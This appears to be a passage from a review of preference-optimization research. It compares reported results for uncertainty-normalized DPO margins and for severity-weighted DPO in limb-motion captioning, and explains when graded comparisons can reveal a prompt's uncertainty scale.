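*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports much larger gains with Llama 3.1 8B. With a Skywork reward model as the judge, the paper's best method had win rates of 68% and 65% against DPO on two sets of HelpSteer3 prompts, counting ties as half a win. Its answers were also shorter on average. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the method's length-controlled win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO.

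That method makes three changes to DPO at once. It adds a margin based on the stated strength of the rater's preference, divides each prompt's result by a learned scale meant to reflect uncertainty, and averages the log-probabilities over the length of each answer. The headline results therefore can't show how much the preference strengths contributed. A simple test would be to set all the margins to their average while keeping the other two changes.

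*Graded Preference Optimization for Limb-Motion Captioning* (2026) isolates the effects of the parts of its loss better, although it concerns descriptions of human movement instead of chat. The team added a weight and a margin to DPO, both based on how serious an error was, and tested them separately and together. With Qwen2.5, a measure of how accurately the captions described actions rose from 12.0 to 12.3 with the weight, 13.2 with the margin, and 14.1 with both. With Qwen3, it rose from 19.7 to 19.9, 20.1 and 23.1, in the same order. The margin helped more than the weight, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found for reward models. These runs varied the loss but not the severity values, so a constant margin might have produced some of the gain.

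Khorasani and colleagues also prove that, if the model's comparison values are known exactly, known margins can separate a prompt's scale from the differences in reward only if the margins can't all be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each answer. Margins calculated by subtracting scores can always be written this way, so they never reveal the scale. Margins from graded comparisons sometimes do reveal it. For example, if a rater marks A over B, B over D and A over D all as "slightly better", stored as 1, no set of numbers fits, because the first two margins would make the third 2. Graded comparisons have this advantage only when raters compare several pairs for the same prompt, and most prompts in the datasets that Khorasani and colleagues used have just one pair.
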